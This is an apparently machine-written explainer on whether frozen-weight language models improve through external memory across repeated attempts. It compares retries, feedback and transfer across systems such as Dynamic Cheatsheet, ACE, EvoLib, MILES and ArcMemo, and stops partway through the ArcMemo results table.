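# Learning from memory across repeated attempts in language models with fixed weights

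## What stays fixed and what changes between attempts

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces more text. Its behavior depends on a very large set of numbers, called weights, which its developer sets during training. Ordinary use after training does not change the weights. A model whose weights stay fixed is called frozen.

A model with fixed weights does not store anything from its earlier attempts. If it fails at a programming task and somebody explains why, the explanation affects it only while it stays in the model's context, the text the model reads before and while it answers. Context can change behavior a great deal. Given a few worked examples of an unfamiliar task, a large model will often handle the next case correctly with its weights unchanged. Researchers call this in-context learning and demonstrated it widely in 2020. But the context has a limited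 length, and it usually starts empty with each new task.

External memory can carry information from one attempt to the next while the model's weights stay fixed. The software that surrounds the model, often called a harness, saves text or code after some attempts and places part of it in the context of later ones. The saved material might be a trajectory (the full record of what the model wrote, did and observed), a one-line warning or a working program. Researchers want to know whether such a memory makes a model with fixed weights better at problems it has not yet solved. The answer matters to companies that want to avoid frequent retraining and to arguments about AI systems that improve themselves.

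The CLE Team's *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a test of whether AI systems get better with experience, puts the distinction into one formula:

$$(\theta_{n+1}, s_{n+1}) = U_n(\theta_n, s_n, e_n)$$

Here θ stands for the weights, *s* for everything the system keeps outside them, *e* for the experience available at stage *n*, and *U* for the rule that turns experience into changes. For a frozen model, the right-hand side becomes (θₙ, sₙ₊₁). Anything such a system carries from one problem to the next must therefore be in *s*. An experimenter can restore the original system exactly by deleting *s*, which is hard to do with a person or a retrained model.

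Each place for storing experience has weaknesses. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) points out that context takes effect at once but lasts only for a session, and that models use long contexts less reliably. An external store survives between sessions, and people can correct or delete single entries, but an entry may rank so low in the search results that it never reaches the model again. Experience trained into the weights needs no searching, but it is hard to locate or remove, and the training can damage older abilities.

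### The basic loop

Ho, Si and colleagues (2025), in *ArcMemo*, set out the usual procedure as a short algorithm. In plain words:

1. The harness reads the memory and puts the entries that look relevant into the model's context.
2. The model attempts the problem.
3. The system gets feedback, such as a test result, a correct-or-wrong mark or the model's own judgment.
4. The model, or a second model, writes something about the attempt into the memory.
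5. The harness clears the context, keeps the memory and moves on to the next problem.

Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026), in *Learning on the Job*, ran this loop on 97 customer-service tasks at a simulated bank. All three work for The Memory Company, which makes the memory system they tested. The model searched its memory for rules, talked to a customer played by another model and changed entries in a database. A program then compared the final database with the correct one. After the conversation, the model wrote one rule of the form "when this happens, do that".

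In the experiment, the benefit of memory depended heavily on the feedback step. In one condition, the model learned only whether it had succeeded, so after a failure it could write down only what to avoid. In another, it also received the correct sequence of actions after a failure. With the open-weights model Mistral Large, the success rate per trial was 1.6 times that of a system without memory in the first condition and 2.6 times in the second.

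Feedback can also do harm. Ho and colleagues store only attempts that pass a check, because lessons from a flawed attempt would carry the mistake forward. But a flawed attempt can still be marked correct. In their work on *Hippo*, a memory system for agents (models that act in several steps through tools), Song, Wu and colleagues (2026) found web tasks where the answer "N/A" was marked correct although the search behind it had failed or stopped early. A memory built only on success marks stores such an attempt as a method that works.

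### Four ways for a score to rise

Suppose a system solves half of a problem set at first and 60% later. It may have had more independent tries at each problem, one of which succeeded. It may have retried a problem using feedback from an earlier attempt at it. It may have used notes it wrote while working on other problems. Or someone may have changed its weights. Only the use of lessons from other problems counts as learning from memory that transfers to new problems.

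Surveys of the field classify methods differently, which is one reason that claims of "self-improvement" are hard to compare. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) separates methods that make a lasting change to the system's state from methods that only use more computation. It counts external memory as state, so it groups memory with weight changes. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) separates methods by whether they change the weights, so it groups memory with extra sampling.

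In practice, the causes of improvement are mixed. *Continual Learning Exam* tested 17 combinations of model and harness on professional assignments under two rules. One allowed a single submission, while the other gave diagnostic feedback after a failure and allowed one revision. The median completion rate was 5.3 percentage points higher under the second rule. That gain combines the effects of a second try and of feedback on the same assignment. Because an agent has to pass each level before attempting the next, the gain also includes some successes on levels the agent would not otherwise have reached.

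The banking result has a similar problem. Each of the 97 tasks was repeated four times, and the memory was kept between rounds, so a correction written after the first failure was available when the same task returned. Corrections let the model solve 22 of the 84 tasks that the system without memory never solved. This is good evidence that a frozen model can store and apply an answer, but much weaker evidence about tasks for which nobody has supplied one.

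### What extra tries do on their own

Extra tries can raise a model's score even if it learns nothing between them, so the gain is easy to mistake for learning. Suppose a model solves one problem nine times in ten and another one time in ten. With a single try at each, its average score is 0.50. If it gets two independent tries at each problem, and a problem counts as solved when either try succeeds, the chance of failing is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 on the easy problem and 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 on the hard one. The scores become 0.99 and 0.19, which average 0.59. With eight tries the average would be about 0.78, though the model would be no more likely to solve either problem on its eighth try than on its first.

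This is repeated sampling, and the scoring rule is oracle@k: a problem counts if any of *k* attempts solves it. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, showed how far it can go. One model of that time solved 15.9% of the problems in SWE-bench Lite, a collection of real software issues, with one try each. With 250 independent tries it solved 56%. To estimate such figures without much noise, they made *N* attempts at each problem, counted the successes *C*, and averaged this quantity over the problems:

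$$1 - \binom{N-C}{k} \Big/ \binom{N}{k}$$

The fraction is the share of possible groups of *k* attempts that contain no success. With ten attempts, one success and *k* = 2, 36 of the 45 possible pairs contain no success, so the problem scores 1 − 36/45 = 0.20.

The word "oracle" matters because something has to recognize the successful attempt. Software tests can often do that. On a set of mathematics problems with no such checker, Brown and colleagues found that the share of problems with at least one correct answer rose from 82.9% to 98.44% between 100 and 10,000 samples. Over the same range, the largest improvement from any of their methods for choosing an answer was from 40.50% to 41.41%.

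The effect is smaller for a recent model, but still large enough to matter. Song and colleagues ran OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol without memory on four sites of WebArena, a set of tasks on simulated websites. It succeeded in 64.3% of attempts and solved 73.6% of tasks at least once in eight attempts. If its chance of success had been 64.3% on every task, it would have solved practically all of them within eight attempts. The tasks evidently differ in difficulty, since the model never solved about a quarter of them and succeeded in roughly 87% of attempts on the rest. A memory that helped with that quarter would let the model solve tasks that it didn't solve through retries alone. Song and colleagues conclude that a self-improving method has to beat direct retries under the same feedback and the same definition of success.

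### What counts as a new problem

Researchers use "new problem" for three situations, and a gain in one of them need not appear in the others.

In a stream, problems arrive one at a time, and the experimenter scores each before the system learns from it. The next problem is new to the memory, but it may closely resemble an earlier one. For example, one WebArena task asks for a private project on the software-hosting site GitLab with two named people as members. After eight attempts, mostly failures, the Hippo memory held a note that an inviting link on the project page leads to documentation and that members have to be added elsewhere. On each of four similar tasks, the model failed all eight attempts without memory and succeeded on all eight with the note. The gain on these different tasks is real, but they were similar enough to the first that the lesson needed little generalization. *Memory-Centric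 Continual Learning* grades transfer by distance, from a replay of the same episode, through an unseen variant of a familiar task, to a distinct task that shares only some structure.

When a system makes several passes over the same set of puzzles, "new" can mean still unsolved rather than unseen. Ho and colleagues argue that notes from one pass may help the system solve the remaining puzzles in the next. That may be right, but the system has already tried those puzzles. A solution in the second pass could come from chance on another try, from feedback on that puzzle or from ideas found in other puzzles, and we can't tell which from the score alone.

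The strictest test uses problems held out entirely. Song and colleagues used a sequence of 450 software tasks and paused at intervals to test the memory, without updating it, on the first 50 tasks and on a fixed set of 50 unseen ones. After 400 tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol with Hippo solved 86% of the familiar tasks and 82% of the unseen ones. Two earlier memory methods, Agent Workflow Memory and ReasoningBank, helped at first and then dropped below their no-memory baselines. The drop came sooner on the unseen tasks, so a test on familiar tasks alone would have shown it later. *COUNTERMEM* (2026) reports the same rise and fall for ReasoningBank on held-out tasks, while the score of its own method kept rising as it processed more source tasks.

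### Control conditions

Four comparisons do most of the work of separating memory from its rivals.

| Comparison | What the comparison system has | Explanation it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | The same model and tools, with all experience erased before each problem | The model could already do this, or the later problems were easier |
| Full history | Everything from earlier attempts, placed in the context unedited | Any past text would have helped as much as the selected notes |
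| Fixed memory | Notes or documents that never change | Reference material helps, whether or not the system adds to it |
| Equal compute | No memory, but as much inference compute, spent on longer or additional attempts | The memory system simply did more computing |

The no-memory system is also called the stateless baseline. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) defines gain as a system's score on a problem with accumulated experience minus its score on the same problem without any. It subtracts the baseline score because a rising curve is weak evidence of learning when problems differ in difficulty. A strong model can also score high throughout without learning anything, while a weaker one improves steadily from a low base.

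Keeping the full history in context is a stronger baseline than it sounds. In tests by Asawa and colleagues, it outperformed systems built to manage memory. The baseline in the banking experiment had a fixed memory of about 700 policy documents it could search, so the improvement there was beyond what those documents provided. A stricter comparison freezes the notes the system itself wrote, to test whether further updating adds anything.

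Researchers have left out equal-compute comparisons more often than any other kind. Writing and retrieving notes takes extra model calls, and the notes lengthen the context. Hajimiri, Aminbeidokhti and colleagues (2026), in *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?*, gave a plain web agent up to 15 steps per task and agents with one of three memory or skill systems up to 10. With Google's Gemini 3 Flash on WebArena, the plain agent solved 44.8% of tasks and the others between 39.3% and 41.0%. The plain agent also used fewer tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. The step limits matched compute only approximately, because nobody can fix in advance how many tokens a web task will need.

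The result does not hold everywhere. In *COUNTERMEM*, a control that made several attempts and kept the best one used 8.2 to 10.0 million tokens, compared with 2.9 to 4.8 million for the memory method, and still scored lower on average. *Enhancing Software Engineering Through Closed-Loop Memory Optimization* (2026) instead matches the number of attempts, scoring agents with and without memory on the best of four. For one coding agent without memory, best-of-four scoring alone raised the score from 39.25% to 43.00%, so a memory system allowed to keep its best attempt could have gained nearly four points even if its memory had no effect.

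Two further checks are rarer, and one is a placebo test. In *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) replaced an agent's stored lessons with irrelevant text or meaningless symbols. In their test of ReasoningBank, removing the lessons lowered scores, but replacing them with nonsense often made little difference, so the benefit apparently did not come from the lessons' content. By contrast, emptying stored trajectories or replacing them with unrelated ones sharply lowered scores on most tasks.

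The other check is to run each system more than once. Renor (2026), in *One Run Is Not Enough*, ran a small coding agent twice without memory under identical conditions, and 19% of the tasks flipped between solved and unsolved. Across 98 paired tasks, an automatic reminder of the agent's last finding made no measurable difference, but the data were consistent with anything from a loss of about eight points to a gain of about six. Many published gains from memory are about that size, so a single run of each system cannot establish them.

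### From Reflexion to persistent memory

The modern versions of the loop date from 2023. The systems of that year ran on GPT-3 and GPT-4, which are far behind current models, but these systems still illustrate the distinctions well.

In *Reflexion*, Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023) had a model write a short reflection after each failure and read it before trying again. The harness kept at most the last three reflections. The system solved 130 of 134 household tasks in a text-based game over 12 rounds. The comparison agent got the same retries without the reflections and stopped improving between the sixth and seventh rounds, so extra tries cannot explain the difference. But each reflection was used to retry the task that had produced it, so the experiment shows that feedback helps on the same problem and does not test whether it helps on other problems.

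*Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) came closer to transfer. Its agent played the video game Minecraft by writing small programs. When a second copy of GPT-4 rated a program as successful, the harness stored it in a library under a description of its purpose, and the agent could retrieve the five most relevant entries for later tasks. For the final test, the researchers emptied the agent's inventory, put the agent in a new world and set four unseen tasks, with three runs each. With the library, the agent completed all 12 runs in about 18 to 21 rounds of prompting on average. Without it, the agent completed 11 and needed about 26 to 36 rounds. The stored programs clearly made the agent faster on unseen tasks but hardly changed which tasks it could complete.

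By 2025 researchers were building memories that persisted across sets of reasoning problems. In Dynamic Cheatsheet, the model rewrites a single page of notes after each problem and reads all of it before the next. Ho and colleagues instead stored general ideas as separate entries and selected a few for each puzzle, so the memory could grow without filling the context window.

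## Experiments on streams of new problems

Dynamic Cheatsheet is the simplest memory system that designers have tested on a stream of problems by comparing the same model with and without it. Three later systems, ACE, EvoLib and MILES, are meant to fix weaknesses in this kind of memory.

### One shared note

Suzgun, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Cheatsheet*, gave a model a single document to maintain. Write $x_i$ for the *i*-th problem, $M_i$ for the note at that point and $\tilde{y}_i$ for the model's answer. The cumulative version repeats two steps:

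$$\tilde{y}_i = \mathrm{Gen}(x_i, M_i), \qquad M_{i+1} = \mathrm{Cur}(M_i, x_i, \tilde{y}_i)$$

The generator (Gen) and the curator (Cur) are the same model with different prompts. The generator reads the whole note and answers the problem. The curator then reads the note, the problem and the answer, and writes a new note that keeps what looks useful and drops what looks wrong. The curator gets no feedback on whether the answer was correct, so a plausible mistake can enter the note and stay there.

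The retrieval version changes the order so that the curator revises the note before the model answers. The system first finds the three earlier problems most similar to the new one and gives them to the curator, along with the model's old answers. The curator then revises the note with the new problem in view. This can help when a test mixes subjects, because the system can retrieve a relevant old problem even if the note no longer mentions it.

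Suzgun and colleagues tested two leading models of 2024, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. One baseline was a minimal prompt. A stricter one used the memory system's own detailed prompt, including its instructions for writing and running Python code, but left the note empty. Another added the three similar past cases to the prompt without a curated note. The table gives the percentage of problems solved on the AIME, a hard American high-school mathematics competition, and on the Game of 24, an arithmetic puzzle.

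| Test and model | Minimal prompt | Full prompt, empty note | Past cases only | Cumulative note | Retrieval and note |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (30 problems), Claude | 23.3 | 36.7 | 43.3 | 50.0 | 46.7 |
| AIME 2024, GPT-4o | 20.0 | 36.7 | 26.7 | 36.7 | 40.0 |
| AIME 2020–24 (133 problems), Claude | 6.7 | 30.1 | 39.1 | 38.4 | 40.6 |
| AIME 2020–24, GPT-4o | 9.8 | 24.1 | 24.1 | 20.3 | 24.8 |
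| Game of 24 (100 puzzles), Claude | 12 | 10 | 11 | 14 | 14 |
| Game of 24, GPT-4o | 10 | 19 | 6 | 93 | 99 |

The measured gain depends heavily on the baseline. On the 133 AIME problems, Claude's accuracy rose from 6.7% with the minimal prompt to 40.6% with the complete system, which uses retrieval and a note, but most of that rise came from the better prompt. Claude solved 40 problems with the full prompt and an empty note, 52 with past cases pasted in, and 54 with the complete system. Experience from earlier problems therefore added about 14 solved problems, two of which came from curating that experience. GPT-4o solved 32 problems with an empty note and 33 with the complete system.

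Extra computation does not obviously explain Claude's gain on AIME 2024. Suzgun and colleagues also had Claude answer each question three times with the full prompt and took the most common answer, which scored 33.3%. The three answers together used roughly 1,500 tokens, while the cumulative note used about 1,800 and scored 50.0%. However, taking the most common of three answers is a weak use of extra computation, and the two scores differ by five problems.

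The method also needs a suitable model. The smaller GPT-4o-mini did worse on AIME 2024 with either kind of memory than with the minimal prompt. The early reasoning models o1 and DeepSeek R1 showed small or inconsistent gains, which Suzgun and colleagues attribute to the models' long-winded solutions being poor material for notes.

### The Game of 24

In the Game of 24, a player combines four numbers with the basic arithmetic operations to make 24, using each number once. Given 7, 7, 8 and 11, one answer is 8 × (7 + 7 − 11). GPT-4o solved 10 of 100 such puzzles with the minimal prompt and 99 with Dynamic Cheatsheet, the largest gain in the paper.

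Early in the run, GPT-4o wrote a Python program that tries every combination. The four numbers have at most 24 orders, and with 64 choices of three operations and five ways to place the brackets, this gives at most 7,680 expressions, which a computer can check almost instantly. The curator copied the program into the note, and on later puzzles GPT-4o ran nearly the same code with new numbers.

The control with the empty note also allowed Python, so GPT-4o could have written the program afresh for any puzzle, but it solved only 19. The memory therefore made GPT-4o reliably use a method it could already produce but usually did not. With the same memory system, Claude kept doing the arithmetic by hand, and its score rose from 12% to 14%.

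This is transfer, since the later puzzles were new to the system, but it is an easy kind because one program solves every puzzle and only the inputs change. A person could probably have got the same result by putting the program in the prompt at the start. We therefore can't infer much from the 89-point gain about how much the same memory would help on problems that need different methods. Suzgun and colleagues found the same pattern in a task where the models fill in the missing operators in an equation. Both models reached 98–100% after saving a short program. They acknowledge that the method works best when the test problems share a structure.

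Code matters on the AIME too. *MILES* (Tong and Gong, 2026) tested Dynamic Cheatsheet on the newer GPT-4.1-mini with and without the ability to run code. Without it, the score fell from 62.3% to 44.0% on AIME 2024 and from 59.3% to 31.0% on AIME 2025. Simply asking the model to think step by step, without notes, scored 48.7% and 44.7%, so the notes seem to have hurt performance when the model couldn't run code. With a larger budget and a majority vote over several answers, the version without code reached 60.0% and 53.3%, almost exactly what majority voting achieved without notes.

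### Small edits instead of rewriting

Dynamic Cheatsheet requires the model to rewrite its whole memory after every problem. Suzgun and colleagues noticed that the curator sometimes wrote something like "previous content preserved" in place of the content, which was then lost. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports a more extreme case on AppWorld, a set of tasks in which an agent writes code to operate simulated email, file and other applications. After 60 steps the memory was 18,282 tokens long and accuracy was 66.7%. At the next step the model rewrote the memory in 122 tokens, and accuracy dropped to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent scored with no memory. Zhang and colleagues call this context collapse.

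Their own method, ACE, stores a playbook: a list of separate entries, each holding a strategy, a fact about the domain or a common mistake. Every entry has an identifier and two counters, for how often the model has marked it helpful or harmful. One model plays three roles:

1. The Generator reads the playbook, attempts the task and marks which entries helped or misled it.
2. The Reflector examines the attempt and any feedback, and extracts lessons.
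3. The Curator turns the lessons into a few new or changed entries.

Ordinary software then merges the changes into the playbook and removes near-duplicates. The model never rewrites the whole document, so a single bad step cannot erase it. In a test that built the playbook from training tasks, the agent averaged 53.3% on AppWorld's normal tasks without a playbook, 56.9% when the model rewrote the playbook in full, and 70.3% with small edits.

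For the stream experiment on AppWorld, Zhang and colleagues used the open-weights model DeepSeek-V3.1 and gave it no correct answers, but the agent still got useful feedback from seeing whether its code ran. The score averages completion rates for single tasks and for groups of related tasks, on a normal and a harder set. The agent scored 42.4% without memory, 51.9% with Dynamic Cheatsheet and 59.5% with ACE.

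However, the ACE run that scored 59.5% started with a playbook built from the training tasks. ACE scored 56.1% when it started with an empty playbook, as a pure stream experiment requires. This was still a gain of 13.7 points, mostly from the harder set, where the share of single tasks completed rose from 41.5% to 61.4%. But ACE's lead over Dynamic Cheatsheet fell from 7.6 points to 4.2. On the normal set, a later model, GPT-5.1, improved from 54.2% to 65.8% with ACE.

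Results on two financial benchmarks depended on feedback. FiNER asks a model to label items in financial filings with one of 139 categories, and Formula asks it to calculate quantities from such filings. When ACE received the correct answer after each problem, DeepSeek-V3.1's accuracy rose from 70.7% to 76.7% on FiNER and from 67.5% to 76.5% on Formula. Without correct answers, accuracy rose to 78.5% on Formula but fell to 67.3% on FiNER. A wrong category produces no error message, so the Reflector has little evidence of the mistake and can record it as a lesson. Dynamic Cheatsheet without correct answers reduced accuracy on both benchmarks.

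Running ACE on FiNER cost $2.90, against $17.70 for Dynamic Cheatsheet, because ACE writes much less. It still costs more than using no memory. In an AppWorld test, an agent with a finished playbook read about 366,000 tokens per task, compared with 172,000 without one. Caching lowers the price of rereading the same text, but other researchers later judged ACE's gains small for its cost.

### Weighting entries without correct answers

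As the list of entries grows, the system has to decide which ones to include in the context. ACE counts how often each entry has been marked helpful or harmful. EvoLib, the system presented in *Test-Time Learning with an Evolving Library* (Xu, Sordoni and colleagues, 2026), instead estimates how much each entry improves the model's score, without access to correct answers. It stores skills and insights. A skill is a reusable piece of a solution, such as a function, a solved sub-problem or a sequence of actions. An insight is a sentence about a common mistake and how to avoid it.

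The system filters library entries by their similarity to the new task, then draws up to ten skills and ten insights at random, favoring those with higher weights. After an attempt, the model extracts new entries. If a new entry closely resembles an old one, the model merges the two.

The main part of an entry's weight is a quantity that Xu and colleagues call Future Information Gain. For an entry *z* it is

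$$\log(\text{mean score with } z \text{ in the context}) - \log(\text{mean score without } z)$$

If attempts that use an entry average 0.6 and attempts without it average 0.3, the entry's value is log 2, or about 0.69. The system averages these values over many tasks, so one lucky attempt has a limited effect. Skills also get credit if they came from an unusually good solution. The model estimates the scores itself. In mathematics the system favors the majority answer, in programming the model writes tests for its own code, and in tasks with many steps it judges how many sub-goals it has reached.

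Only two of the five benchmarks were single-pass streams, and both were run with OpenAI's o4-mini. On 60 PDDL planning puzzles, the success rate was 62.8% without memory, 65.0% with Dynamic Cheatsheet and 72.8% with EvoLib. On 90 simulated science experiments in ScienceWorld, EvoLib scored 57.4% against 53.3% without memory, a difference of about four tasks. ReasoningBank scored 56.7% and Dynamic Cheatsheet 55.9%. These are averages of three runs. Among the success rates, only EvoLib's lead over the next-best method on PDDL was statistically significant.

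How well the model judges its own attempts may explain why the two gains differ. All the attempts it judged successful on PDDL were successful, compared with only 30% on ScienceWorld. Two benchmarks are too few to confirm this explanation, but it is consistent with what happened to ACE on FiNER.

EvoLib's larger gains came from repeated attempts at the same problems, where extra tries can also raise the score. On 93 problems from the Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament, o4-mini scored 57.0% with one try and 77.4% with EvoLib. It scored 74.2% when it made independent tries at about the same cost and chose its best answer. On 148 programming tasks from BigCodeBench, GPT-4o scored 29.7% with one try, 37.2% with independent tries and 40.8% with EvoLib, which made about 100 attempts per task. On LiveCodeBench, another programming test, EvoLib scored 70.0%, the same as a method that repeatedly combines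 candidate solutions to the same problem and has no memory across problems.

So most of the improvement over a single try was available without sharing anything between problems, though sharing does seem to help further. When Xu and colleagues gave each BigCodeBench task its own library, scores were lower than with a shared one, and the gap widened as the system used more compute.

### Choosing an entry at each reasoning step

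The systems described so far add memory entries to the context before the model starts on a problem. Tong and Gong's system, MILES, chooses an entry partway through a solution. Each entry pairs a sub-goal, the purpose of one reasoning step, with an instruction for achieving it, such as simplifying an expression by substitution. MILES stores the sub-goal as an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings.

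For each new problem, the model first writes ten answers. If enough of them agree, the system treats the majority answer as correct and returns it. It then explores further solutions to that problem, groups similar reasoning steps and has the model summarize each group as a new instruction. It also records which instructions led to the majority answer, and trains a small neural network for each instruction on these records to predict whether that instruction will help at a given point in a solution.

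If the ten answers disagree, the system turns to its memory. The model proposes a goal for the next step, and the system scores each entry with a sufficiently similar sub-goal:

$$\text{score} = (1-\beta)\cdot\text{similarity} + \beta\cdot\text{predicted usefulness}$$

For mathematics, Tong and Gong set β to 1, so similarity only filters the candidates and the trained networks rank them. The model follows the top-ranked instruction, finishes the solution and repeats the process from other points. The final answer is a majority vote over all the solutions.

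The language model stays frozen, but the small networks in its external memory are trained as the stream goes on.

Tong and Gong tested four models on six benchmarks in mathematics, science and engineering, though not every model on every benchmark. MILES had the best or joint best score in 21 of the 22 combinations. The exception was GPT-4.1 on AIME 2025, where Dynamic Cheatsheet scored 47.3% and MILES 42.7%. The results for GPT-4.1-mini allow a rough division of the gain:

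| Method | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | 48.7% | 44.7% |
| Majority vote, no memory | 59.7% | 53.7% |
| MILES with its memory disabled | 59.3% | 53.3% |
| Full MILES | 66.4% | 60.3% |

About 11 points of the 18-point gain on AIME 2024 came from generating more answers, and 7 points, or about two of the 30 problems, came from the memory. On the four other benchmarks, the same model gained one to three points over majority voting.

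The memory also has to be large enough. On the two AIME tests, Tong and Gong explored 40 solutions to each problem on which the answers agreed. When they explored only 20, MILES scored 51.3% on AIME 2025, slightly less than with its memory disabled. Wrong majority answers seemed to do little harm. On AIME 2025, four of the 17 majority answers the system accepted were wrong, but training the networks only on the correct ones made almost no difference. Tong and Gong suggest this is because a solution with a wrong final answer can still contain many sound steps.

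### What a single pass can establish

The main advantage of a single pass is that the memory cannot contain an answer or a correction for the problem the model is solving. Any improvement over the same model without memory must come from other problems or from other parts of the memory system, such as better prompts and extra answers. Controls like the empty note and the disabled memory can separate these two sources. A stream also resembles ordinary use, in which a company's requests arrive one after another and nobody sorts them into training and test sets.

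An average over the whole stream can hide how performance changed along the way. Because the memory starts empty, the average understates the benefit of a mature memory. It also doesn't show whether the gain was still growing at the end. GPT-4o's gain on the Game of 24 must have come almost at once, since it missed only one puzzle in 100, leaving little room for further improvement.

The problems in a stream usually come from one benchmark, which contains many problems of the same type. AppWorld groups its tasks into sets of related ones. Tong and Gong ran one of the few tests across benchmarks. They took the 13 AIME 2025 problems on which GPT-4.1-mini was least certain and supplied a memory built beforehand from other problems. Accuracy was 18.5% without memory, 35.3% with a memory from MATH-500, a general set of competition problems, and 36.9% with one from earlier AIME papers. On uncertain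 physics questions, a memory built from a different science test raised accuracy from 32.0% to 36.8%, while one built from other questions in the same physics test raised it to 46.0%. These results are better evidence of general lessons than any from the Game of 24, and they suggest that memory helps less when it comes from problems on a more distant subject.

Many of these differences are uncertain because the tests are small. Claude's scores of 36.7% and 50.0% on AIME 2024 are 11 and 15 correct answers out of 30. If the two runs were independent, the standard error of the difference would be about 13 points, as large as the difference. Using the same questions in both runs reduces the error somewhat, but Suzgun and colleagues give only one figure for each condition, as do Zhang and colleagues in their main results. Tong and Gong repeat their runs and give confidence intervals, but these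 describe how much the score varies on the same 30 questions, and the gain might be different on another 30.

The methods compared also often use different amounts of compute. MILES explores dozens of solutions per problem, so a comparison with a single answer is weak evidence of how much its memory helps. In another test, Tong and Gong gave the memory systems similar budgets of output tokens. MILES then beat Dynamic Cheatsheet with code by one problem on AIME 2024. The two tied on AIME 2025, where MILES used about a fifth fewer tokens.

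A higher score also does not prove that the model used the content of its notes, as placebo tests by Zhao and colleagues showed. When models do not use the content, Zhao and colleagues attribute it partly to vague lessons and partly to the models already knowing enough to do the task. Tong and Gong address the problem more directly than most by comparing solutions that continued from similar points with and without a selected instruction. The instruction raised accuracy by 0.6 to 10.8 points in all 12 combinations they tried.

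The designers also choose and run the rival systems, and they have more reason to tune their own. Dynamic Cheatsheet appears in all four papers, so its results can be compared:

| Who ran Dynamic Cheatsheet | Model and test | Without memory | With Dynamic Cheatsheet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suzgun and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, AIME 2024 | 36.7% | 50.0% |
| Zhang and colleagues | DeepSeek-V3.1, AppWorld | 42.4% | 51.9% |
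| Zhang and colleagues | DeepSeek-V3.1, FiNER, no correct answers | 70.7% | 68.3% |
| Xu and colleagues | o4-mini, PDDL | 62.8% | 65.0% |
| Tong and Gong | GPT-4.1-mini, AIME 2024 | 48.7% | 62.3% |
| Tong and Gong | GPT-OSS-20B, AIME 2024 | 86.7% | 39.3% |

The last row is weak evidence against learning from memory. GPT-OSS-20B is a small open-weights reasoning model that solves most of the test unaided, and Tong and Gong attribute its collapse to an overly complex prompt. Researchers trying to make Dynamic Cheatsheet work with that model would presumably have changed the prompt. Results for a new method can be biased the other way, because its designers can adjust it until it works on the models and tests they report. In later comparisons by other researchers, both ACE and Dynamic Cheatsheet fell behind simple baselines.

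## Updating memory between passes over the same puzzles

When a system goes through the same set of problems a second time, it can use notes from the whole first pass on every problem it has not yet solved. In their ArcMemo experiment, Ho and colleagues compared a memory that stays fixed across passes with one that the system keeps updating. They concluded that updating helps and called the result a form of self-improvement. The evidence for this is weak, because the updated memory had a clear lead only after two retries, and chance could easily produce a lead of that size.

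### ARC-AGI-1 as a test bed

François Chollet published the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles in 2019 to measure how efficiently a system acquires new skills. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids, and the same rule turns each input into its output. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new input. In one puzzle, the rule is to count the cells of each color, draw a column of that height for each color, and sort the columns.

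The puzzles' rules require no specialist knowledge. They combine simple operations such as counting and sorting in many ways, so an idea from one puzzle can help with another that looks different. This makes the puzzles a reasonable test of whether notes transfer.

The example pairs in each puzzle also provide feedback. Ho and colleagues asked the model for a Python program that performs the transformation, instead of the output grid that the official test requires. If the harness runs the program on the example pairs and it fails to reproduce them, the rule is wrong, and the model can learn this without seeing the puzzle's answer. Passing is weaker evidence, since a program can fit every example and still fail on the new input.

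### Two kinds of notes

Ho and colleagues designed ArcMemo around the idea that notes should be abstract. Suppose one solved puzzle yields the rule "if A and B hold, do C" and another yields "if D holds, do E". A new puzzle might require E when B holds and C when D holds. Notes that record the two complete rules fit this puzzle badly, but separate notes on each of the five ideas, A to E, can be recombined to fit it.

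Memory entries were tested in two formats. In the simpler one, each entry describes a situation and suggests what to try in it. The model decides how general to make each entry, and some were too specific. For example, from the column puzzle it wrote a single entry that combined counting, drawing columns and sorting.

The other format borrows from programming. Each entry is a concept, which can be a type of object, a structure or a routine. It has a title, a description, a list of parameters, an output type, cues for when it is relevant and notes on how to write it in code. A parameter can itself be a routine, so the column puzzle yields a general "sort objects" concept with a parameter for what to sort by, and the same entry covers sorting by height, color or position. The types show which concepts can be combined, because the output of one routine can be the input of another.

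The two formats also differ in how the system writes entries. Commercial reasoning models often hide their reasoning, so for the situation format a second model reconstructs a plausible line of thought from the finished program and extracts entries from it. This model only adds new entries, without considering existing ones. For typed concepts, the model first turns the program into pseudocode, because working directly from the program tended to produce notes about minor coding details. It then reads a compressed version of the memory and either adds concepts or revises old ones.

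Abstract notes are harder to retrieve. A common method compares an embedding of the puzzle's description with an embedding of each entry. In an early test with an older model, o3-mini, notes retrieved this way lowered the score from 26% to 22%. Most of them were irrelevant, and a few very broad entries were retrieved repeatedly. For the situation format, Ho and colleagues therefore had a vision model describe the puzzle in words, separating observations from guesses, and had a language model pick the most relevant entries. For typed concepts, a reasoning model started from the relevance cues, then tried to fill in each concept's parameters and used the types to find further concepts.

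More abstract notes apply to more puzzles, but they help less with each one. In a pilot on ten puzzles, the model solved four with the most detailed handwritten notes, and generally fewer as the notes became less specific.

### Results with a fixed memory

The main experiment used o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2025, on 100 puzzles drawn at random from the 400 in the public evaluation set. Ho and colleagues filled each memory beforehand with notes on 160 training-set puzzles for which other researchers had written Python solutions by hand. They allowed zero, one or two retries, each with feedback from running the earlier program on the examples.

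The official rule allows two attempts per puzzle, which corresponds to oracle@2. Ho and colleagues ran each condition three times and averaged the score over the three possible pairs of runs. With two retries, each run can produce up to three programs, so a puzzle can count as solved after as many as six. The "cheatsheet" in the table is their version of Dynamic Cheatsheet, which they froze to match the other conditions.

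| Memory | No retries | One retry | Two retries |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.17 | 66.67 | 69.00 |
| Cheatsheet, fixed | 57.67 | 65.67 | 71.33 |
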